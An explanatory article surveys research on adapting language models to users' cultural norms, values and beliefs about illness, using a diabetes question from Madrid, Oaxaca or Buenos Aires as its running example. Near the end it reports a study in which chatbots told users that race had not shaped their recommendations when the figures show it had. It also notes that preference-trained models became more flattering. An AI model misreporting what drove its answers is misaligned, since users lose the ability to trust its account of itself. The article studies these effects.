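# Adapting language models to cultural norms, values and beliefs about medicine

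## Culture, values and beliefs about illness, and why language is not enough

People in many countries now ask language models about their health. Cultural adaptation means making a model's answers fit people whose norms, values and ideas about illness differ, which is a separate task from translation. Suppose someone writes in Spanish, "The doctor says my mother has diabetes. What should she eat, and does she really need the tablets?" The message might come from Madrid, a village in Oaxaca in southern Mexico, or Buenos Aires. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) uses these three places to illustrate that people who share a language can still differ in their beliefs about health, the clinical norms around them and the care they can get.

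A translation can get the words right in all three without accounting for what the family cooks, which medicines the nearest clinic stocks, whether the mother also sees a healer, who in the family will decide about the tablets, or what she thinks caused the illness. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that patients struggle to follow dietary advice that does not fit their own food and cooking. Even official guidance can differ between countries. Bui and colleagues compare guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while the one in German-speaking countries uses a tool with around fifty variables in addition to bone density, age and gender.

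### Norms, values and beliefs about illness

A norm is a shared expectation in a community about how people should behave in a given situation. Some communities, for example, expect relatives to take a large part in decisions about treatment, and a doctor who speaks only to the patient breaks an unstated rule. A value is a more general aim or priority, such as tradition or independence, that a person or community uses to judge actions. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) distinguishes norms from values by scope. Norms usually concern specific actions or situations, while a value like honesty applies at work, at home and among strangers. People also rank their values, and most decisions trade one off against another. A patient who puts independence first may want to know every detail of a grave diagnosis and make the final decision about treatment,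 while one who puts tradition first may want a family elder to hear the news before anyone else.

A medical belief is what a person believes about the cause, meaning and proper treatment of an illness. One example from AHRQ is the belief that talking about a bad outcome will make it happen. A routine list of possible complications is alarming to someone who believes this.

The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called a person's own account of an illness an "explanatory model" (the term is unrelated to language models). In *Patients and Healers in the Context of Culture*, he distinguishes it from general beliefs about sickness, which people hold before anyone falls ill. People form an explanatory model for a particular episode of illness, drawing partly on those beliefs. A full model answers five questions: what caused the illness, when and how it began, what it does to the body,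 how severe and how long it will be, and how to treat it. Patients tend to answer only the questions that matter to them, often vaguely, and they change their minds. Doctors have explanatory models too, so Kleinman proposed a rough score for the difference between the patient's model and the doctor's. Each question gets 0 for agreement, 1 for a minor discrepancy and 2 for a major one, for a total between 0 and 10. If the doctor blames a bacterium, the question about cause gets 1 when the patient blames a virus and 2 when the patient blames a ghost.

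Two hospital cases in *Culture, Illness, and Care* (Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good, 1978) show how far such an account can be inferred from a person's background. In one, a 26-year-old Guatemalan woman who had lived in the United States for ten years had a severe bowel disease, and her doctors were feeding her through a vein. She had grown up believing that health depends on balancing "hot" and "cold" foods. Since she could no longer eat, she could not keep that balance, and she concluded that the doctors had given her up for dead. She also blamed the illness on witchcraft by her fiancé's sister. She was angry and withdrawn until a psychiatrist asked for her view and treated it with respect, without claiming to share it.

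A handbook of Guatemalan folk medicine might have alerted someone to the hot and cold foods, but no handbook would have helped with the other patient. She was a white Protestant grandmother in Boston, recovering from heart failure, who repeatedly made herself vomit and urinated in her bed. Her doctors had told her that she had "water in the lungs". As the wife and daughter of plumbers, she pictured her chest as connected to two outlet pipes, and she was trying to drain the water. She stopped after being given an explanation with diagrams.

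Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good think a doctor needs to work around or correct such an account only if it affects care. If a patient accepts antibiotics but also wants to wear an amulet, the doctor needs to understand the belief but can leave it alone. If the patient refuses penicillin because it is a "hot" remedy for a "hot" disease, the doctor has to find a way of "neutralising" the drug within the patient's own scheme, or else try to change the patient's mind, which they call very difficult.

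### Where a model's default values come from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on judgments by people and other models about which of two answers is better. More recently, they have added worked reasoning, much of it mathematics and code. The resulting model has default values, which are the values its answers express when it has no information about the user. Developers choose some of these values deliberately, while others come from the training text and the raters' preferences.

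*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) measured how much cultural content there is at each stage of training, using a language model to tag whether each of 5.6 million items from ten public datasets touched on culture. Among medical items, the share fell from 30.17% in pretraining text to 6.42% in instruction examples, 4.84% in preference data and 0.70% (three of 431 items) in reasoning data. Across all subjects, the share also fell overall but rose between instruction examples and preference data (roughly 65%, 12%, 18% and under 1%). The tagging is rough, since human reviewers often disagreed with the tagger and with each other about what counts as cultural. The datasets also come from different makers, so the figures describe typical training data rather than the data used for any one model. Still, a drop of this size makes it plausible that models get little practice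 late in training on medical questions where the asker's background matters.

Adding languages does not fix this. When Sahu and colleagues added languages to each dataset one at a time, the number of places mentioned kept growing, but the proportion of cultural content stopped rising.

### Matching a community and serving a person

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's answers match the judgments of people in a given community. Personalisation means changing a model's answers to suit an individual user. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from confusing the two. About 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans. A model that reproduced the Danish split exactly would be well aligned with Denmark, but it would still have no way to determine whether a particular Danish user opposed abortion.

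Researchers usually measure cultural values with instruments that social scientists designed for people. One is the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey. Its joint dataset with a sister survey in Europe covers adults in 92 countries, with samples nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion. The questions are about work, family, politics, religion and security. Some scholars doubt that answers from different countries are fully comparable.

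Schwartz's scale is based on his theory of ten basic values, including self-direction, security, conformity, tradition and benevolence, which he derives from the needs of individuals and groups. Respondents rate specific items as guiding principles in their lives. Researchers can use the scale to compare individuals as well as nations.

Geert Hofstede's scale describes nations on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). It grew out of more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls struggling for a long time to analyse the answers person by person before finding that they made much more sense as country averages. Schwartz criticises the dimensions for distinguishing national cultures but not individuals. McSweeney (2013), a critic of Hofstede, quotes Hofstede's own figure that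 nationality explains only 4.2% of the total variance in individuals' answers. So a model that adjusts to a user's country on Hofstede's dimensions relies on real differences between national averages, but these provide very little information about the user.

Clinicians faced this problem long before language models existed, and they have two terms for handling it well. Cultural competence is the knowledge and skill that let a clinician care for people from other backgrounds. Clinics teach it in courses, and AHRQ advises them to track how many staff have completed one and to build relationships with community leaders who can explain local customs. Cultural humility is closer to an attitude, in which clinicians examine their own values and those of medicine, treat patients as the experts on their own lives, and expect to keep learning.

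These can conflict, because a course on a group's customs also gives people material for stereotyping, which means applying a group's typical traits to a person regardless of evidence about that person. The agency advises asking patients questions such as what they call their problem, what they think caused it, how much they want to know about a serious condition, and whom else the doctor should talk to. In the agency's view, the plumber's wife also had a culture, because occupation and age are sources of culture, along with religion and ethnicity.

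### Does skill in a language bring its speakers' values?

A doctor can ask about a patient's background, but a model often gets only one typed question. The language of that question may be its only cultural cue, meaning anything in the input that suggests the user's background. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are fluent in a language, such as Danish, also pick up the values of its speakers. They tested nine models from three families: Google's Gemma 2, AI2's OLMo 2, and OpenAI's series from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these with much stronger models.

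Because models tend to agree with whatever a user puts to them, the researchers did not ask for their opinions directly. They asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, and to summarise the ten replies. The prompt was written in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and named no country, so the language was the only clue to where the citizens lived. GPT-4.1 mini, a language model used as an automatic judge of the answers, then marked each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. On a sample of 200 statements, it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

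The score for a topic is the share in favour among those who took a side. If seven are for, one is against and two are neither, the score is 7 ÷ (7 + 1) = 0.875. The World Values Survey gives a matching score for real people. If 80% of Danish respondents supported same-sex marriage, Denmark's score on that topic would be 0.8. Cultural alignment is the rank correlation between the two lists of scores, where 1 means the model ranks the topics in the same order of popularity as the population and 0 means no relation. A model could therefore overstate support for every topic and still score well if it got the order right.

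Rystrøm and colleagues used up to 299 usable responses for each model and language. They estimated whether alignment rises with a model's benchmark scores in the language, allowing for how consistently the model answers. They also checked whether each model was closer to American values than to those of the countries where the language is native. For English, they compared the United States with countries like Kenya and the United Kingdom.

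| | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2: alignment as skill grows | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| OLMo 2: alignment as skill grows | rises (0.44) | rises (0.29) | no clear relation | no clear relation |
| OpenAI: alignment as skill grows | no clear relation | no clear relation | falls (−0.24) | falls (−0.30) |
| Models closer to US than to local values | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

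Each slope is based on only three models, so the individual coefficients are weak evidence. The disagreement between model families matters more, because if fluency in a language generally brought its speakers' values with it, every family should have shown this. Even the best alignment scores were only around 0.7. When asked about the same topic again, the models also gave less consistent answers than the survey populations do when researchers resample them.

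In the last row, the American lean appears weaker in the smaller languages. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that Danish and Dutch, each spoken mainly in one country, have more uniform training text, which counteracts the lean, whereas English and Portuguese mix several countries. That may be right, but the preprint of the same study calls for caution. It tested six of the models, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, and found the American lean in five of them in Dutch and in none in Portuguese, nearly the reverse of the last row. Both versions found that skill in a language does not reliably bring the values of its speakers.

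The study did not include Spanish, though the researchers name it as a good next test, and like Portuguese it has speakers in many countries. The study also barely covered medicine. The topics listed in the preprint include divorce, bribery, trust in the army and whether men make better political leaders, and abortion is about the closest to health. A model could match Mexican opinion on all of these topics and still fail to describe what people in Oaxaca think causes diabetes.

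### The steps of adaptation

The language of a question does little to determine which values and beliefs the answer should reflect, so models have to be adapted deliberately. The first step is to decide whose views to follow. The answer about the mother's diabetes could follow the prevailing view in Mexico, the view in her village, or her own wishes where they differ from both. The model then needs to learn about the user from earlier messages, from stored details, or by asking questions as a clinician would.

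It makes sense to change the answer only after that. Developers can train the model further or change its input, for instance with cultural prompting, which instructs a model to answer as or for someone from a named culture. Fitting the meal plan to the family's kitchen is uncontroversial, but researchers and doctors disagree about how far the medical content should vary. The last step is testing, and the easiest test is to check whether the model's answers agree with a national survey, but this cannot show whether the mother understood the advice, could cook the meals, or took the tablets.

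## Deciding whose values a model should match

Suppose a developer wants the answer about the mother's diabetes to match Mexican values. The developer first has to decide whose judgments count as Mexican, whether to collect them through general questions about life or through cases like this one, and what to accept as evidence of a value, such as a questionnaire, a written answer or a rating of a chatbot's reply. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied these choices with Re3Culture, a dataset they collected from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They found that each choice changes which values the model is supposed to match.

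### Who counts as the community

For Re3Culture, Yao and colleagues accepted people whose nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and self-identified culture were consistent with one another. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. Prolific, a platform many academics use to find participants, had only dozens of workers in China and Singapore, so local firms did the recruiting. They tried to cover different ages and genders in every country, regions in China, metropolitan and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and ethnic groups in Singapore.

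The researchers report more than 700 participants, but their tables list 924 (210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore). They wanted a varied sample rather than an exact match to each country's population. The screening probably excluded many recent migrants and people who grew up between two cultures, for whom adapting a model may be hardest.

Every participant filled in Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires. The researchers used the Schwartz answers to calculate ten value scores per person, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then subtracted each person's average from that person's scores, so that the scores showed priorities and not a general tendency to agree. They averaged these scores within each group and defined the distance between two groups as the average gap across the ten values.

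This distance was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306, or about 86% as large, between demographic subgroups within a culture. Average priorities therefore differ nearly as much between age groups, regions or ethnic groups inside a country as they do between the four countries. Chance may inflate the subgroup figure, because subgroups are smaller than whole samples. The distance between cultures might also be larger in a comparison with Brazil or Nigeria, since China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian history. Even so, a developer who interviews only young people in Seoul cannot assume that their values match those of Koreans in general.

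### Matching an average or a distribution

When members of a community disagree, "matching" them can mean several things. Imagine that researchers ask 100 people how much say the family should have in a sick parent's treatment, from 1 (the parent decides alone) to 5 (the family decides alone). Forty people answer 1, ten answer 3, twenty answer 4 and thirty answer 5. The average is exactly 3, an equal say, which only ten people chose. Three models could each have some claim to match this community:

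| What the model does | Its average answer | Distance from the community's distribution | Chance of agreeing with a random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Always answers 1, the most common answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Gives each answer as often as the community does | 3.0 | 0 | 30% |

The distance is half the sum of the differences in each answer's share, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The model that always answers 3 matches the average perfectly but gives 90 out of 100 people an answer they did not choose. The model that copies the distribution describes the community perfectly, but two sisters who ask it the same question about the same parent could get opposite answers. It also agrees with a random member of the community less often than a model that always gives the most common view. The model could make better use of the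 distribution in a conversation by telling the sisters that families in their community differ on this and asking what their parent wants.

Yao and colleagues define cultural value alignment as matching the distribution of a community's value judgments across many sensitive situations. Surveys can supply such a distribution. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, codes each respondent's chosen option as 1 and every other option as 0, then combines the responses using weights that correct for the survey's demographic make-up.

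The scoring rule matters as much as the data. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) proposes scoring a model on each question by the share of respondents who chose the same option. This score corresponds to the last column of the table. The rule uses the whole distribution of responses, but a model gets the highest score by always giving the most common answer.

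A close match can also be an accident. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey for alignment with OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, although nobody had instructed the model to answer as a Mongolian. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its estimates widely will appear well aligned with the country. The ranking used the percentages the model gave when asked how opinion divides. When a model chooses its own answer, its probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, so it may describe a community's disagreements fairly well and still give everyone the same advice.

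Developers who lack participants often ask a model to role-play them. Yao and colleagues tried this with models including GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked for the model's own judgment, or had it answer as someone from the target culture or as a person with a particular demographic profile. On the questionnaires, role-play brought the model's answers closer to the community's, but answers from random subsets of the real participants were much closer still. On concrete cases, role-play did not consistently help.

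The simulated answers also varied less between demographic profiles than real people's answers vary between subgroups. They matched adults under 45 better than older people and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The set-up may explain part of this, because the researchers generated only one answer per profile, at a setting that allows little randomness. A developer who builds a target from simulated members would still be likely to represent older people and small minorities least well.

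### Personal values and perceived community values

Real participants can also describe a community in two ways. Yao and colleagues had them answer each case twice, once with what they believed their community broadly expects, even if they disagreed, and once with what they personally thought was right. When asked whether a person should stay in the background, one participant in Singapore ranked modesty and restraint in public first for the community. In the personal answer, the same participant ranked rewarding competence and achievement first and left modesty out.

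The two sets of questionnaire answers were also similar but distinct. People's beliefs about their community help show which norms are widely known, but they favour the most visible norms, can repeat stereotypes, and may lag behind what people now want for themselves. Personal answers avoid guesswork about neighbours, but combining them mixes shared values with individual preferences. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that people distinguish cultural expectations from their own preferences. Its participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, where they often recognised the cultural expectation but were more willing to choose the personal option. For example, a daughter in Oaxaca might know that the neighbours expect her eldest brother to decide about the tablets, but think this is wrong.

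The written answers in Re3Culture probably overstate the gap between people's personal views and their community's. Reviewers failed any participant whose personal and community answers were highly similar in more than 80% of cases, and those who failed had to revise their work. Someone who shared the community's outlook on nearly everything would have had to find differences. Reviewers also sent back community answers that they thought represented only a very small minority, which makes each community look more united than it is. The similarity rule did not apply to the questionnaires, so the gap found there is better evidence.

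In nearly every culture tested, the simulated members' values were closer to those people thought their community held than to people's personal values. A developer who relies on simulated members will mostly get people's beliefs about what their community values.

### From a questionnaire to a concrete case

Both questionnaires ask about life in general, whereas users ask models about particular problems. Yao and colleagues therefore assembled questions from chat logs and earlier datasets, and used GPT-5.2 to remove those that depended on facts or seemed unrealistic. Participants chose from the remaining questions, and could answer one only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, difference from other cultures and realism. The 15 topics included health, with subtopics such as vaccination, mental health and end-of-life decisions. For each question, participants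 ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed inappropriate replies. Because they had to pick questions on which they thought their culture was distinctive, the dataset is a poor guide to how often culture matters in ordinary requests.

The researchers then checked whether a person's questionnaire predicted how that person ranked values in a specific case. If it did, someone whose questionnaire puts tradition above self-direction would also rank them that way when advising a friend who wants to leave a secure job. The questionnaire predicted the order of a pair of values with an accuracy of about 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. It did contain some information, since questionnaires from people with very different profiles were less accurate.

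Some of this weakness may come from the measurement. Participants chose only about three values per case, in everyday words such as "being honest and transparent", and GPT-5.4 assigned each to one of Schwartz's ten values. But priorities also changed with the subject. In cases about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153 of the total). In cases about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A patient who values her independence at work may still want her family to decide about an operation, and a general score for independence would not help a model predict this. Training a model on survey answers has the same limit.

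### What ratings of answers reveal

Companies already collect people's ratings of chatbot answers to train models, so it would be convenient if those ratings also revealed people's values. The best-known public dataset for studying this is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a model. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values, and two about a matter on which people in their community disagree. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants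 rated possible reasons for their choice and added written comments. All of them were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

In the opening survey, participants disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, while accuracy, good writing and helpfulness all averaged above 85.

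Yao and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about values and controversies for 200 of these people. GPT-5.4 labelled the reasons people gave in their written comments for preferring an answer. Across 775 conversations, only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual content. Mentions of values did not rise steadily as the competing answers grew further apart in values, though one would expect them to. Values came up in 5.7% of comments where the answers were closest, 15.5% and 13.9% in the two middle quarters, and 10.4% where the answers were furthest apart.

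The 11.4% probably understates how much values matter, because it counts only people who raised them unprompted. Participants were asked to comment on what had been good, bad or missing in the conversation, not on why they had preferred one answer. They rated their reasons for that choice in a separate part of PRISM. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that they gave their values an average rating of 67 out of 100, against 82.6 for helpfulness. The 67 is an average across all types of conversation, including casual ones. Values therefore do seem to play a part, though they ranked fifth of the seven reasons offered.

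The ratings also depend on features that have little to do with values. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message and found that an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, while each additional standard deviation of refusal and disclaimer language lowered the score by 2.14 points. A developer who trained a model on thousands of ratings collected in Oaxaca might mostly teach it to write longer answers.

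Even a person's own written answer can leave their values unclear. Yao and colleagues describe two participants in Singapore who considered whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. Both replied that it should remain a personal choice, although one had put educating people with facts and figures first and the other had put people's freedom to choose their own lives first. Similarly, a doctor would need to have different conversations with a patient who refuses a tablet because she fears the drug and one who refuses it because she will not start it without her husband's agreement.

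Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people to rank their values for each case. To test these rankings, they had an automatic judge compare them with the written answers. The judge rated the answers consistent with the stated values 95.3% of the time, and 84.5% of the time after the researchers swapped the top two values. The first figure is high partly because reviewers had already sent back answers that did not fit their rankings. The small drop after the swap means that most answers fit either order of the top two values. Explicit rankings seem to be better evidence than ratings, but they are more reliable for identifying the relevant values than for ordering them.

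### The community or the individual

Whatever the evidence, the developer still has to choose whether a model should match the values of a community or of an individual. Yao and colleagues argue for the community, because a single worldwide target hides differences between populations, and adapting to each individual takes a lot of data that a model does not have about a new user. They also point out that many questions are about other people. Someone who asks how to decline a blind date arranged by older relatives needs to know what the relatives will find rude, which a model cannot learn from that person's own preferences.

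More than 80% of the people surveyed in the four countries called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary". This is weak support, since three of the four possible answers expressed some degree of necessity.

One argument against matching a model to a community's values is that people differ within every group researchers have measured. In PRISM's sample from the United States, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it competed with three others chosen at random. A model that gives a community a good average result can also leave its minorities worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated different groups choosing one model for the whole country. When 100 white participants chose, the average result for the population was better than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

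Yet data about individuals have so far helped only slightly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. The researchers had trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on everyone's ratings together, and another that also learned from each person's own ratings. In blind conversations, people preferred both to the original model, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to predict which answers people would prefer. Information about the person raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of general preferences raised it by 1.11.

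These results don't show that a model should match the values of a community. The pooled model learned from people all over the world, so its results don't support choosing Mexico or Oaxaca as the unit. Both studies also measured what people like in an answer, and the trained models in PRISM-X became wordier and more inclined to flatter. People may want much the same style from a chatbot and still disagree about who should decide on an operation. Having models play the users would not be a safe way to settle such questions. When GPT-4o played each PRISM-X participant, the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones.

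The choice is easier when it depends on what the user is asking. If a user wants to know how a village will react to something, the model should match the community, and the most relevant evidence is what its members believe others expect. If the question is about a person's own treatment, that person's wishes should decide, and information about the community can only suggest what to ask. Yao and colleagues mostly agree. They describe community information as a starting point to revise, which should not override the values a user has expressed.

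In the case of the mother with diabetes, deciding to match an individual's values leaves open which individual, because her child is the one typing. A model that adapted perfectly to its user would match the child's values. The child may care most about keeping her alive as long as possible, while she may care more about eating with the family as she always has.

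## How a model learns about a user's background

Someone who asks a model about their mother's diabetes knows what she cooks and whom she trusts, but a model that starts with one message does not. It has to rely on what the user states outright, a profile, a name, the wording of the question, earlier conversation, or details stored from previous chats. Users provide some of this information on purpose and some without noticing. Someone who writes "we are Zapotec and my mother also sees a healer" (the Zapotec are an indigenous people of Oaxaca) presumably wants the model to take this into account, but someone whose account happens to display a surname may not want the model to consider it.

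### Stated identities and profiles

Users' statements about themselves are the most reliable of these hints, but they often reveal less than they seem to. "We are Zapotec" identifies a group but doesn't show whether the mother follows its customs. A profile, a short list of attributes such as age, education and region, has the same weakness. In the Re3Culture data, even a full questionnaire about people's values barely predicted how they ranked values in a concrete case, and a profile contains far less information. Profiles also go out of date, and users may never have seen the one the model receives.

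Models react strongly to a stated identity. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Newer models have since replaced all seven. The researchers sent about 120,000 invented requests for universities in the United States, or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no clue to the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as a charity that mainly serves Black communities, or used features of a dialect. The researchers then looked up what share of the students or residents in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

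Stating a race changed the recommendations most for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned race, apparently because the models' defaults already suited them. A Black user who states their race may well want the model to consider it, but the resulting recommendations could be narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to these users housed only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those from Gemini 1.5 Pro housed more than half. A model told that the mother is Zapotec could be similarly narrow, suggesting only the three or four dishes mentioned most often in writing about Oaxaca.

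### Names

A name can reach a model through a sign-up form, a pasted document or a stored memory, and users often don't think of it as information about their culture. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) added 900 names from 30 cultures to requests for suggestions and studied how the answers changed. They tested four open models and ran a smaller test on GPT-4o mini. The models made strong assumptions about people's backgrounds based on names from several of the cultures.

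Some people would welcome suggestions adapted to the culture their name implies. But many names are common in several countries. A María Hernández could live in Madrid, Oaxaca or Los Angeles, and she may have taken her husband's surname. Pawar and colleagues point out that relying on names can assign people to the wrong culture and hide differences among people assigned to the right one.

Names seem to matter less when a question has one right answer. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with three other hints about race over 14.8 million prompts, using GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The questions concerned salaries, the law and health, for example whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. The right advice never depended on the user's race. For each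 prompt, the researchers measured how much adding a hint changed the model's answer. They then calculated how closely these changes matched across prompts, where 1 is a perfect match.

Names associated with Black Americans and with white Americans produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. So the models reacted to being given a name, and hardly to the group it suggested. However, the correlations are averages over three models, so GPT-5.2 could have followed a different pattern.

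### Language, dialect and passing remarks

A user's dialect can indicate where they live more precisely than their language can. Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and Buenos Aires, but someone who writes *vos* for "you" is more likely to be in Buenos Aires. This doesn't indicate what they believe about diabetes. People also pick up dialects from friends and the internet, and many members of a group don't speak the dialect associated with it.

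The effects of dialect are hard to interpret because writing in a dialect changes the wording of the whole question. Tonneau and colleagues rewrote their prompts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The resulting shifts in responses correlated at only about 0.49 with those from other hints that the user was Black, while the shifts from names and from stated identities correlated with each other at about 0.84. A model may therefore be reacting to unfamiliar grammar as much as to a presumed identity. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of hint across seven models. They found closer agreement overall, but still enough variation to change a study's conclusions about bias.

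In the recommendation study, dialect had little effect on which places the chatbots chose, but it affected how they described those places. All the users had the same transport needs, yet the chatbots emphasised buses and the subway to Black users and access by car to Asian users. A passing mention of something associated with a group had a clearer effect. It consistently shifted the recommendations towards places where more of that group lived or studied, even though the user had not asked for this and might not belong to the group.

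A user who suspects this might ask the model about it, but in tests by Kantharuban and colleagues, a denial was poor evidence that race had played no part. After each set of recommendations, they asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The neighbourhoods that GPT-4o suggested to Black users were 35.6% Black on average when the model acknowledged that race had played a part and 15.9% when it denied this, compared with a baseline of 12.5% when the request gave no clue to race. In every model, recommendations to users who were not white differed significantly from the baseline even when the model denied that race had played a part. Some individual gaps were negligible, though. For Black users asking GPT-4o mini about universities, the figures were 11.18% after a denial and 11.17% at baseline.

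### Earlier conversation

Small hints about a user can accumulate over a longer conversation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations to test whether models draw conclusions about users from stereotyped topics. In each conversation, a simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their identity, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread. Others were stereotypically associated with one of 12 groups defined by age, gender, race or social class, such as miso soup with Asian people. The study tested the small, open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

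Researchers can inspect the numbers an open model computes internally while it processes text. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from these numbers. When asked directly "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But after conversations full of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. In Llama, the figure was 24.6%, compared with zero after neutral topics. The assumption sometimes affected the answers too. When asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

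The probe figures probably overstate what the models inferred about the user. The researchers trained the probe on introductions, so in a conversation about miso soup it may partly detect the topic. Six stereotyped requests in a row is also more than most real conversations contain.

More worryingly, the topics of a conversation could outweigh a gender the user had already stated. When later topics, such as clothes design or beer, fitted a stereotype of another gender, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. In Gemma's answers to questions where gender was relevant, mentions of the wrong group rose by between 7.8 and 26.3 percentage points.

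Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adjusting their internal numbers in the direction the probe associated with a given group. This worked well for restoring an identity the user had stated. When users had not stated an identity, the researchers pushed the models towards "no information", but the answers then generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It seems harder to remove a model's guess about a user's identity than to replace it with the identity the user stated.

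### What assistants store about their users

An assistant without memory loses a wrong guess about a user's background when the conversation ends, but most major assistants now keep some information between chats. Researchers from Germany, India and the Netherlands examined the ChatGPT archives of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), they found 2,050 stored memories from 65 of these users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% contained information described as "psychological insights" in a passage quoted by Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026).

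Some memories were inferences, as when one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a sensible guess, but the user might have been choosing a present. The percentages may not hold for ChatGPT today, because the sample is small and OpenAI introduced a new memory system in January 2026, after the researchers collected their data.

Developers' documents are a more current source on what assistants keep about users. The table draws on Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and an early-2026 Google help page on Personal Intelligence, a feature that connects Gemini, Google's assistant, to a user's other Google data. The entry on Gemini and sensitive subjects comes from 9to5Google (2026), which quotes Google.

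| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini with Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can use | Topics saved during chats; on paid plans, searches of past chats | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, YouTube |
| Sensitive subjects | Does not save health, ethnicity or religion unless the user opts in | May remember them if the user shares them | Avoids unprompted assumptions about subjects such as health, but discusses them if asked |
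| Removing a fact | Delete the saved topic; deleting the chat is not enough | Delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it | Delete the chats and disconnect the app that contains it |

Users can switch off each of the three systems, altogether or for a single chat. Fortune (2026) reports that Personal Intelligence is off by default. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts. Claude lists everything in its memory by topic, and the user can read and edit the list. ChatGPT offers a summary, and may show which chats, files or emails contributed to an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the list of sources may not include every factor. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account, which again raises the problem of guessing a user's background from their name.

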